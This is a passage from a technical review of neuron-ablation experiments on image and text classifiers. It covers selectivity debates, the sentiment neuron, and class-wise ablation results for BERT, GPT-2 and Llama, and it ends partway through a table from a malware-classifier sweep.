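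Neuron 38 ranked seventh for B-LOC and fourth for I-ORG. When Xin and colleagues ablated neurons in B-LOC's order, accuracy on both labels dropped once they reached neuron 38. The same happened more mildly in I-ORG's order. Ablation for B-PER or B-MISC had a smaller effect on the other label, which they attribute to less overlap between those two rankings. Yet the published top-ten lists share exactly one neuron in each pair, neuron 38 for B-LOC and I-ORG and neuron 29 for B-PER and B-MISC. The presence of a shared neuron in two top-ten lists therefore does not determine how much accuracy the second label will lose.

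Xin and colleagues also trained three more networks from different random starting points. Different neurons carried the information each time, but the relations between labels recurred. Neurons sensitive to the first word of one type of name tended to be sensitive to its later words too, and I-LOC, I-ORG and I-MISC tended to share neurons. They suggest that the neurons track the broad type of a word and whether a name has already begun. If so, a neuron that looks specialised for B-LOC may track a property that several labels share.

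### Selective units and overall accuracy

By then researchers on image networks were already arguing over whether neurons that respond to one class matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had set out to explain why some networks do well on new data while others merely memorise their training set. They found that memorising networks suffered more when units were zeroed, and went on to ask which units mattered most. They measured each unit's class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

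selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest mean activity for any one class, and μ_rest is its mean activity on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on its highest class and 1 on the others scores 0.5. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

They then zeroed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting change in test loss, which measures prediction error across all classes. In a small network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues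 concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that interpreting networks through them could be misleading. They acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low selectivity score, but they found similar results with mutual information, which gives such units a higher score.

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues later saw the same pattern in two image networks (*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, 2020). Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting non-selective ones significantly reduced it. But networks with both kinds of unit performed best, so the researchers did not conclude that the selective ones were useless.

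### What the average over classes hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the result but disputed the conclusion. They zeroed single units in AlexNet, an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. Removing a unit in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, though overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point for every unit.

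Both sets of numbers can be true because the overall drop is the average of the class drops when every class has the same number of test images. The losses on hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, which lowers the average over 365 classes by about 0.1 points. A loss in one class affects overall accuracy less when there are more classes. For example, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 12.5 points with four classes, 5 with ten and 0.14 with 365.

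The same arithmetic explains how selective units can seem the least important. Suppose removing one unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of three classes, for a total of 60, while removing another lowers it by one point on every one of the 365 classes, for a total of 365. Removing the second unit lowers average accuracy about six times as much, although no class loses more than a point. When Zhou and colleagues compared units in this way, removing more selective ones reduced overall accuracy less, as in the earlier work, but did more damage to the worst-affected class.

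Gains on some classes can also hide losses on others. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) zeroed each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer of a small digit classifier. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that ablating 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz in an audio model improved accuracy on country and pop.

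The largest class drop will look substantial even for an unimportant unit, because among 365 classes, some will lose a few images by chance whenever anything in the network changes. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's values at random, zeroed one coordinate of the rotated version, and recorded the largest class drop as before. Chance inflates that figure just as much, but the drops for real units were still larger. The worst-hit classes also matched what the units responded to, as with beds and bedrooms.

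The reply did not establish that selectivity shows which class depends most on a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class would lose most when the unit was zeroed. On units from two networks outside its training data, the classifier was right 38% of the time, which is far above chance with 365 classes but still wrong for most units.

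Removing groups of units had much larger effects. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units barely lowered it. If the search used the test images, these losses may be overstated. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided that risk by ranking units on training images and measuring the drop in accuracy on separate ones.

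Their network, VGG-16, sorted images into the same 365 kinds of place. The four units in its last convolutional layer that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed, of 512 | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
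| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort column reports balanced accuracy rather than recall. Ski resorts and all other places each count for half of the score, so guessing gives 50%. If the network seldom mistakes other places for ski resorts, the fall from 81.4% to 53.5% means that recall dropped from roughly 63% to 7%. For the last row, Bau and colleagues kept only the 20 units and removed the rest, a test that most later studies of text classifiers leave out. It showed that the units needed to recognise the class were also nearly enough on their own. The result held across the 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 units left its accuracy at 53.0% on average, and removing all the others lowered it by only 3.6%.

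Calling the four ski resort units "class-specific" can be misleading, because a unit that responds to snow or trees helps identify any class whose pictures contain them. Bau and colleagues found that the units that most closely matched a recognisable concept were the ones that mattered to many classes.

### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a second reason why selectivity had looked unhelpful, which is that removing one neuron from a network with many spare neurons often changes nothing. They therefore removed neurons cumulatively. Meyes and colleagues observed such redundancy directly when they zeroed units 12 and 19 together. The network then misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still classified correctly after losing either unit alone.

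Amjad and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on three image datasets, with 35 to 50 random starting points for each setting. They ranked neurons by how much a neuron's output reveals about the class, and by how much its behaviour on one class differs from its usual behaviour. When they ranked neurons across the whole network, neither measure reliably indicated importance, which agreed with Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked each layer separately, removing high-scoring neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing low-scoring neurons did less.

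The reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or changes direction when the groups are pooled. Neurons in the first layer score low because they detect general features that are weak evidence of the class on their own, but all later layers depend on them. Neurons in the second layer score high, but many duplicate one another. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons in the whole network therefore removes first-layer neurons first, which severely damages the classifier. The within-layer result was clear for networks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, and much weaker for networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalisation, which rescales values during training. The result also concerns overall accuracy, so it does not extend what Zhou and colleagues found about individual classes.

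Scores for single neurons miss information that neurons carry only in combination, as Amjad and colleagues show with a two-class example. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, and the class is "positive" exactly when one is on and the other is off. The two neurons together determine the class, but a ranking based on individual neurons would put both at the bottom because each carries no information about the class on its own.

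### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation could not settle the dispute. Ablation removes a unit from a network that developed with that unit in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units. They instead added the selectivity index to the training objective, which let them lower or raise selectivity during training.

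In ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on 200 classes of small photographs, reducing mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. A further test checked whether the selectivity had merely moved from single units into combinations of units. Even the most selective combinations found were less selective than before, though only barely in the last two convolutional layers.

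This is strong evidence that an image network can manage without very selective units, and it is consistent with the bed unit result. A network that has learned to recognise bedrooms through one unit loses that ability when the unit is removed, even if another network could have learned to do the same task with fifty units. An ablation experiment on a trained classifier tests how that particular network depends on its units.

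Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why selective units appear if networks can do without them. In ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell everywhere except in the last group of layers. Suppressing it from the start harmed the finished network, but suppressing it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They suggest that selective units in the early and middle layers remain from a crude first solution. Throughout training, zeroing selective units did less damage than zeroing random ones in those layers, but more damage in the last group. Selectivity is therefore a better sign of importance near the output, where Haider and colleagues later looked in their text classifiers.

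### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the best-known single neuron in a text model. Radford and colleagues trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to its final state to classify reviews as positive or negative. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on one unit alone was right 92.30% of the time, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units. They interpreted these figures as showing that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value during text generation also made the generated reviews mostly positive or negative, respectively.

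If one unit carries information useful for classification, the other 4,095 units might carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*) tested this by deleting the unit and measuring classification accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
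| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy rose slightly. Of 1,000 classifiers trained on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, most beat the sentiment neuron.

However, Donnelly and Roegiest fitted a new classifier after each deletion, which could draw on the remaining units. Their result shows that the information exists elsewhere in the LSTM, but not that the original classifier was using it. The original classifier gave the sentiment neuron an exceptionally large weight, so zeroing it without refitting might well have changed many labels. Retraining can repair much greater damage. When Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most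 important layers of an image network, a single pass of further training brought accuracy back to within a point of the original.

Leavitt and Morcos found the sentiment result hard to reconcile with *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, where ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. The refitted classifier may partly explain the discrepancy.

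### What transformer studies have re-tested

Work on sentiment in transformers has mostly moved from single neurons to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Removing a direction subtracts that combination from the hidden state, which changes many neurons a little instead of setting one to zero. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), removing a sentiment direction from every layer and position of the language model Pythia-2.8b reduced its accuracy on reviews it had originally classified correctly from 100% to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

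Two later studies added random controls. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant feeling impaired sentiment classification in three language models, while removing random directions of matched size lowered scores by at most 0.88 points. The classifier was fitted to the intact model and not refitted after the removal, a test missing from the work on the sentiment neuron. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), removing a seven-dimensional space of emotion directions lowered two models' scores on a set of tweets by 9.33 and 9.67 points, compared with 0.78 and 0.46 for random spaces of the same dimension. These results show that the models use information about sentiment, but not whether any one neuron in a transformer matters as much as the LSTM's sentiment neuron seemed to.

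*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes an experiment that partly re-tests the dispute over selectivity by switching off 28 neurons in a language model. When the experimenters chose the neurons whose estimated impact differed most between HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and random text, performance on HellaSwag fell by 17.8%. Switching off neurons with a high average impact on all inputs, or random neurons, made almost no difference. Selective neurons mattered more here, the opposite of what Morcos and colleagues saw. But the experiment compared one task with everything else and scored only that task, so its measure resembles Zhou and colleagues' class accuracy more than an overall average.

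The same problem with averages appears in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which reports ablations of neurons selective for the roles that words play in a sentence, such as who acts or where the action happens. One role accounted for 55.8% of the test items and another for 5.6%, and the paper cautions that overall F1 may not reflect the effect on any particular role.

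Xin and colleagues proposed applying their method to transformers next. Haider and colleagues came closest to doing this in their experiments on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, although they zeroed large groups of neurons at once instead of adding them one by one.

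## Ablation by class in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama

Haider and colleagues circulated their experiments in 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They mainly studied range masking, which zeroes a neuron only when its value falls in the band typical of the target class. For comparison, they also zeroed whole neurons, one class at a time, in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. BERT lost very little accuracy on some classes, while Llama's accuracy fell close to chance on most classes.

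### The models and the datasets

Two of the five datasets, IMDB and SST2, have only a positive and a negative class. IMDB consists of film reviews, and SST2 of single sentences from such reviews. AG-News has four kinds of news. Emotions contains short messages labeled sadness, joy, love, anger, fear or surprise. For example, "i feel romantic too" has the label love. DBPedia-14 contains short encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, including companies, athletes, villages and films.

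The three models differ in much more than their architecture:

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the task | Models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online | Three passes over the training data | None, only a few examples in the prompt |
| Where the label comes from | A head with one row of weights per class | The next token, out of the full vocabulary | The next token, out of the full vocabulary |
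| Neurons zeroed | 50% (384 of 768) | 50% (384 of 768) | 30% (about 920 of 3,072) |
| Test items | Include the model's mistakes | Include the model's mistakes | Mostly items that the model first got right |

In each model, Haider and colleagues zeroed the hidden-state coordinates with the highest average absolute values on the target class, at one position in what seems to be the last layer. They zeroed a larger share in BERT and GPT-2 than in Llama because, they say, trained models can lose up to half of these neurons with relatively little effect. The share for GPT-2 on Emotions is uncertain because two tables report the same results, one for 50% of neurons and the other for 30%.

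### The four changes in each model

Each row below is an average over a dataset's classes, with each class targeted in turn. The averages for Emotions and DBPedia-14 exclude the most extreme values.

| Dataset | Model | Target accuracy | Target confidence | Others' accuracy | Others' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2 classes) | BERT | −0.190 | −0.353 | +0.059 | −0.078 |
| | GPT-2 | −0.778 | −0.795 | +0.028 | +0.038 |
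| | Llama | −0.760 | −0.429 | −0.394 | −0.296 |
| SST2 (2) | BERT | −0.051 | −0.313 | +0.031 | −0.046 |
| | GPT-2 | −0.165 | −0.190 | +0.025 | +0.032 |
| | Llama | −0.411 | −0.419 | −0.373 | −0.370 |
| AG-News (4) | BERT | −0.271 | −0.590 | +0.012 | −0.074 |
| | GPT-2 | −0.871 | −0.877 | −0.155 | −0.163 |
| | Llama | −0.934 | −0.725 | −0.660 | −0.572 |
| Emotions (6) | BERT | −0.291 | −0.633 | +0.013 | −0.265 |
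| | GPT-2 | −0.735 | −0.738 | −0.103 | −0.103 |
| | Llama | −0.795 | −0.470 | −0.696 | −0.429 |
| DBPedia-14 (14) | BERT | −0.028 | −0.786 | 0.000 | −0.017 |
| | GPT-2 | −0.810 | −0.845 | −0.154 | −0.177 |
| | Llama | −0.992 | −0.528 | −0.912 | −0.445 |

Three of these rows (GPT-2 on IMDB, Llama on IMDB and Llama on SST2) are averages of the published per-class results, because the published summary contradicts those results. The summary gives GPT-2 and Llama the same figures on IMDB, including a target loss of 0.196, although GPT-2's two classes lost 0.935 and 0.620. Its Llama figures for SST2 are actually the averages of Llama's two IMDB classes.

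A perfect ablation on AG-News would remove one class and leave the other three intact, so BERT and GPT-2 would still label about 71% of test items correctly. Averaged over the four classes and four runs, accuracy after the actual ablations was 89% for BERT, 61% for GPT-2 and 27% for Llama. BERT's ablation was therefore too weak to remove the class, and GPT-2's came closest to the 71% target. Llama's accuracy was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

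On DBPedia-14, Llama lost nearly as much accuracy on the other classes as on the target. When the target was athletes, it got 0.5% of athletes right and 1.9% of everything else. Random guesses among the 14 labels would be right 7.1% of the time. Scores that far below chance suggest that the ablated model often produced words that were not labels, although Haider and colleagues do not report how often.

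Leaving out extreme values lowers BERT's average accuracy loss on DBPedia-14 from 0.046 to 0.028. Haider and colleagues say that they drop the top and bottom 10% before averaging, and their figures match dropping the two highest and two lowest of the 14 classes. For BERT, this removes the two classes that ablation hurt most, artists (a loss of 0.239) and buildings (0.121). Villages lost only 0.001, so BERT's apparent robustness on this dataset varies greatly by class.

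In GPT-2, the effect of zeroing one class's neurons on the other classes varies just as much. Zeroing the Sci/Tech neurons reduced accuracy on Sci/Tech from 0.940 to zero and on the other three classes by only 0.024, which is close to the ideal result. Zeroing the Sports neurons reduced accuracy on Sports by 0.926 and on the others by 0.253. Haider and colleagues suggest that the model spreads some classes over more neurons than others.

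Small differences between Llama's classes are less reliable. Its drops in target-class accuracy on AG-News and DBPedia-14 are all multiples of 0.005, as they would be if each class had 200 test items. With so few items, sampling error alone could explain the difference between the drops of 0.870 on Sports and 0.895 on Business.

### Confidence lost without accuracy

On DBPedia-14, ablation lowers BERT's confidence by 0.786 but hardly lowers its accuracy, the largest such gap in the table. Haider and colleagues call the model remarkably resilient and think fine-tuning gave it distributed and redundant representations of each class. But the drop in confidence shows that the ablation removed most of the support for the target class.

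The size of the loss can be estimated from the probabilities. If a correct class has probability p and its k rivals share the rest equally, its margin is

margin = ln(k p / (1 − p))

BERT's mean probability for the target class on DBPedia-14 fell from 0.991 to 0.205. With 13 other classes, those probabilities correspond to margins of about 7.3 and 1.2. On AG-News, the mean fell from 0.929 to 0.339. With three other classes, those probabilities correspond to margins of about 3.7 and 0.4.

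These figures are rough because a mean hides the spread between items and rival classes are rarely equally likely. Ablation seems to have reduced the margin by about six units on DBPedia-14 and three on AG-News, although AG-News lost almost ten times as much accuracy. DBPedia-14 entries kept their labels because they started with a much larger margin. The remaining neurons favoured the correct class only slightly, so this is weak evidence that other neurons make up for the loss.

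In GPT-2, by contrast, accuracy and confidence fell by similar amounts on all five datasets. On AG-News the drops were 0.871 and 0.877. For most articles, the model seems to have switched from a confident correct prediction to a confident wrong one.

### When the opposite class gains

With only two classes, the class-level results on IMDB show what happened to each kind of review:

| Model | Target class | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy on the opposite class |
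|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | negative | 0.930 → 0.761 | 0.926 → 0.987 |
| BERT | positive | 0.926 → 0.715 | 0.930 → 0.987 |
| GPT-2 | negative | 0.965 → 0.030 | 0.940 → 0.990 |
| GPT-2 | positive | 0.940 → 0.320 | 0.965 → 0.970 |
| Llama | negative | 1.000 → 0.357 | 1.000 → 0.485 |
| Llama | positive | 1.000 → 0.123 | 1.000 → 0.727 |

In BERT and GPT-2, the score on the opposite class rose every time. If GPT-2 still answered with one of the two labels after the ablation in its first row, it labeled 97% of negative reviews and 99% of positive reviews as positive. It could then hardly tell the two apart, and its high score on positive reviews came from labeling almost everything positive. That row therefore doesn't show that the ablation precisely removed negative sentiment.

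The other GPT-2 run did less damage to the model's ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Without the neurons chosen for the positive class, the model still classified 32% of positive reviews correctly and misclassified only 3% of negative ones, on the same assumption. So it kept some information about sentiment but became much more likely to label a review negative.

Zeroing BERT's neurons for negative reviews raised its accuracy on positive reviews by 6.1 points but lowered its confidence on them by 6.6 points. A shift of the decision boundary towards "positive" alone would have raised both. The ablation must also have brought the two logits closer together, so that BERT classified more positive reviews correctly but by a smaller margin.

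Llama lost accuracy on both classes at once. Its accuracy averaged over positive and negative reviews was about 42% in each run, below the 50% expected from random guessing. As on DBPedia-14, this is probably because some of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative".

Haider and colleagues describe the losses on two-class tasks as moderate and take them as a sign that many neurons carry similar information about sentiment. "Moderate" fits BERT on both datasets and GPT-2 on SST2, but not GPT-2 on IMDB, where one class lost 94 points and the other 62.

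### Twelve layers of GPT-2

To choose a layer, Haider and colleagues ran the experiment at every layer of GPT-2 on Emotions, zeroing 20% of the coordinates, or about 154. Averages over the six targets give this picture:

| Layer | Target accuracy | Range over the six targets | Others' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.113 | −0.249 to −0.011 | −0.064 |
| 2 | −0.677 | −0.870 to +0.053 | −0.532 |
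| 3 | −0.719 | −0.901 to +0.022 | −0.840 |
| 4 | −0.651 | −0.858 to −0.239 | −0.708 |
| 5 | −0.633 | −0.873 to −0.361 | −0.590 |
| 6 | −0.686 | −0.895 to −0.143 | −0.773 |
| 7 | −0.661 | −0.908 to +0.106 | −0.754 |
| 8 | −0.551 | −0.776 to −0.092 | −0.445 |
| 9 | −0.509 | −0.810 to −0.133 | −0.443 |
| 10 | −0.430 | −0.733 to −0.230 | −0.138 |
| 11 | −0.514 | −0.923 to +0.047 | −0.246 |
| 12 | −0.571 | −0.718 to −0.416 | −0.060 |

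The target class's loss was much the same from layer 2 to layer 7, so a study that measured only that class would see little difference between these layers and might well prefer layer 3. At layers 3, 4, 6 and 7, the other classes lost more than the target did, so the ranking was not a useful guide to which class ablation would harm.

The most striking result is at layer 2, where zeroing the neurons chosen for joy raised accuracy on joy from 0.933 to 0.986, while average accuracy on the other five emotions fell from 0.931 to 0.112. The model was labelling most messages as joy regardless of their content, so the higher accuracy on joy doesn't show that those neurons had hindered the detection of joy.

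Something similar happened to surprise. When surprise was the target at layer 3, its accuracy rose slightly, to 0.873, and the other five emotions fell to an average of 0.069. The label that the damaged GPT-2 tended to predict depended on which neurons it had lost, because surprise did not stay this accurate in the other five runs at this layer. When any other emotion was the target, the accuracies of the five remaining classes, including surprise, added up to no more than 0.51, so surprise could not have scored higher than that.

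When Haider and colleagues zeroed a fifth of the coordinates at layer 1, the target class lost only 11 points, compared with six times as much at layer 2. They don't explain the difference. They intervene at a single position, so later layers can still gather information about the message from all the earlier positions. That may be why the loss at layer 1 was small, but it should help just as much at layer 2.

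At layer 12, ablation mostly affects the target emotion. Zeroing the neurons for five of the six emotions changed accuracy on the other emotions by between −0.042 and +0.002. Surprise is again the exception, as zeroing its neurons lowered accuracy on the others by 0.300. In the main GPT-2 results for Emotions, ablation for surprise lowered it by 0.301.

Haider and colleagues chose layer 12 of GPT-2 because it combined a large loss on the target with a small loss elsewhere. That is a sensible way to look for a selective intervention, but they publish no comparable layer sweep for BERT or Llama. A different layer among Llama's 28 might have given a more selective result.

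### Neurons that several classes share

Haider and colleagues also counted how many of GPT-2's top 30% of neurons for one class were in the top 30% for another. On IMDB, the two classes shared more than 60% of them, about twice the 30% that two random sets of that size would share.

They take this overlap as a sign of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Some of these neurons may be polysemantic, but the ranking would produce overlap even without them, because it also gives high ranks to neurons that are very active on every class. A neuron at +5 on positive reviews and −5 on negative ones also ranks high for both classes, though it responds only to the difference between them. They show two of the GPT-2 neurons that rank in the top 5% for all four AG-News classes. The values of neuron 480 differ partly between classes, while those of neuron 675 overlap completely.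 Neuron 675 is very active on every kind of article, but its value alone is almost useless for identifying the class.

On DBPedia-14, 11 neurons were in the top 5% for all 14 classes. The top 5% of 768 coordinates is about 38, so all the classes shared more than a quarter of their top neurons.

When an experiment zeroes half the neurons for each class, the sets of zeroed neurons must overlap heavily. With the 14 classes of DBPedia-14, each neuron belongs to seven sets on average. Even with the least possible overlap, two DBPedia-14 classes would share an average of 46% of their neurons, and two AG-News classes would share an average of a third. So none of the BERT and GPT-2 experiments that zeroed half the neurons could have removed only neurons that belonged to one class.

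Yet ablating neurons that classes share does not always hurt the other classes. BERT's neuron sets for the AG-News classes must overlap by at least a third on average, but the other classes lost no accuracy. On IMDB, GPT-2's two classes share most of their top neurons, and the opposite class improved. Zeroing identical sets would have given identical results, so the unshared neurons must explain at least part of the difference between the two IMDB runs.

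Haider and colleagues don't report ablating randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much damage comes from zeroing the same number of neurons regardless of class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* includes this control for an audio model and finds that neurons chosen for a class affected classification more than random ones. Without it, the best available comparison is between classes. On average, an AG-News class in BERT lost 27 points of accuracy when its own neurons were zeroed and gained one when another class's were. Both ablations removed the same number of highly active neurons from the same layer, so general damage can't explain the difference. In Llama, the losses were 93 and 66 points. Any AG-News class lost most of its accuracy whichever class was targeted, and a random control would help to show whether the loss was related to the classes.

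### Why the three models differ

Haider and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences. The first is the training objective. They think training BERT on the task with a dedicated classification head encouraged redundant representations, while training GPT-2 to predict the next token may have led to "more sequential and less redundant concept encodings". The second is that Llama was not fine-tuned, which they think left its representations more vulnerable.

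The training objective cannot explain the differences between GPT-2's own results. The model's target classes lost 16.5 points on SST2 and 78 on IMDB, although both tasks concern sentiment in film reviews and it learned both in the same way. On SST2, GPT-2 was about as robust as BERT on IMDB.

BERT and GPT-2 also differ in how they turn the hidden state into a label. BERT normalises the hidden state inside each layer, before passing it on. If Haider and colleagues zeroed the layer's output, as they describe, nothing rescaled the remaining values before they reached the pooling layer. GPT-2 applies its final LayerNorm after the point where they zeroed the neurons. Suppose half of the hidden state's coordinates have a size of 3 and half have a size of 1, with positive and negative values in balance. LayerNorm divides them by about 2.24. Zeroing the larger half reduces that divisor to 0.71,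 so the remaining coordinates reach the output about three times larger than before.

This could produce much of the contrast between the two models. In BERT, removing half of the support shrinks the differences between logits, so confidence falls while many labels stay the same. In GPT-2, LayerNorm magnifies the remaining differences, so confidence stays high even though the answer may now be wrong. This fits GPT-2's near-equal losses of accuracy and confidence. Nobody has tested this explanation on these classifiers, but repeating the GPT-2 runs with the LayerNorm scale held at its original value would do so. Training the same GPT-2 once with a classification head and once with label tokens would test the role of the training objective.

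The share of neurons removed is the most obvious confound for Llama. It lost 30% of its neurons where BERT and GPT-2 lost 50%, which should have favoured Llama, but it lost more than twice as many neurons in total. Removing the most active neurons may also have caused most of the harm. A ranking by average absolute value puts these neurons first, and Haider and colleagues did not exclude them, whereas Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active MLP units. Setting neurons to zero also contributed, since Llama's other AG-News classes lost only 38 points on average when each removed neuron was instead set to its mean value on Wikipedia text.

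Llama's large losses on classes other than the one targeted probably don't come from testing it only on items it had labelled correctly. With that filter, accuracy could not rise after ablation, but the filter was probably not used in the main results for Emotions. The average baseline accuracy there is 0.815, and 0.536 for surprise, whereas filtered items would give 1.000. Another table in the same paper does give 1.000 for all six emotions. In the main results, Llama's accuracy on the other emotions still fell by 0.696 from a baseline of 0.823, while GPT-2's fell by 0.103 from 0.930.

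Some independent evidence supports the idea that fine-tuning makes a model more robust. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) describes zeroing the most active neurons in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, another family of language models, and measuring performance in medicine. With the top 1% zeroed, both the versions trained to follow instructions and the versions fine-tuned on medical material held up better than the original models. This comparison is cleaner than one between Llama and GPT-2, because the original and fine-tuned versions have the same architecture and produce output in the same way. But the experiment measured overall performance, not the effect on each class, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning would make an ablation more selective. Llama-3's performance also fell more than Qwen2.5's, so the model family matters too.

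The strongest evidence against the second explanation comes from the same untrained Llama. In a further experiment Haider and colleagues tested its choice of the next word or symbol in ordinary text, such as whether a sentence continues with "he" or "she". For each option they collected 500 passages, using 400 to rank the neurons and 100 for the test, and zeroed the top 20%. These are some of the changes in accuracy:

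| Target | Target accuracy | Others' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| he | −0.94 | −0.10 |
| she | −0.96 | −0.21 |
| they | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| question mark | −0.94 | −0.23 |
| exclamation mark | −0.38 | −0.59 |
| opening curly bracket | −0.90 | −0.13 |
| opening round bracket | −0.44 | −0.41 |
| does | −0.95 | −0.17 |
| has | −0.33 | −0.36 |

The ablation was highly selective for "he" and "does" and not at all selective for "has" or the exclamation mark. Across all 13 single words and symbols, the target lost 71 points on average and the others lost 30. On AG-News, the same model lost 93 points on the target and 66 on the others.

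So Llama can show selective effects without any fine-tuning. The comparison is inexact because this experiment zeroed fewer neurons and mainly used a ranking that compares classes. Changing the ranking made only a modest difference in a check on pronouns, where the target dropped 79 points and the others 35 when neurons were ranked by activity. The task may matter more. Llama's original training prepared it to continue a sentence with "he", but to label a news article it must also infer from the prompt what the task is and which answers are allowed. If zeroing neurons impairs that ability, performance will fall on every class. Fine-tuning Llama on AG-News and repeating the ablation with the same share of neurons would show how much the other classes still drop once the model no longer depends on the prompt.

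## How many neurons must be zeroed before a class fails

The drop measured after zeroing one share of neurons doesn't show what zeroing a smaller or larger share would do. When Haider and colleagues zeroed half of BERT's last hidden state, most encyclopedia entries kept their labels but lost most of their margin, so zeroing somewhat more might have changed many of those labels. A sweep repeats the ablation with more and more of the ranked neurons and plots the score against the share zeroed, which pharmacologists call a dose-response curve.

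### Sweeps on malware and emotion classifiers

Sánchez Ochoa, Martínez Beltrán and Huertas Celdrán (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, ran sweeps on five encoder classifiers. Four of them detect malware from system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. Each reads a log of calls as a sequence of tokens and labels it as normal activity or as one of four malicious programs: Bashlite, Bdvl, RansomwarePoC and TheTick. These four models are BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller, six-layer version), and BigBird and Longformer, which can read 4,096 tokens compared with BERT's 512. The fifth is a BERT model trained on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with 28 emotions. The researchers kept only this model's logits for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

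The neuron rankings come from the weights of a linear probe trained to predict the class from the CLS token's hidden states after every layer, all combined into one input. The probe has one weight for each neuron and class. A global ranking orders neurons by the sum of their absolute weights over all classes, and a class ranking uses the absolute weight for that class alone. In a 12-layer model with 768 neurons in each hidden state, each ranking covers 9,216 neurons.

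In the global sweep on the malware classifiers, weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, with larger classes counting for more) changed as follows:

| Share zeroed | BERT | DistilBERT | BigBird | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.683 | 0.608 | 0.785 | 0.852 |
| 5% | 0.686 | 0.608 | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 0.686 | 0.608 | 0.815 | 0.871 |
| 20% | 0.686 | 0.608 | 0.832 | 0.852 |
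| 30% | 0.686 | 0.608 | 0.735 | 0.768 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.608 | 0.581 | 0.535 |
| 75% | 0.482 | 0.499 | 0.246 | 0.097 |
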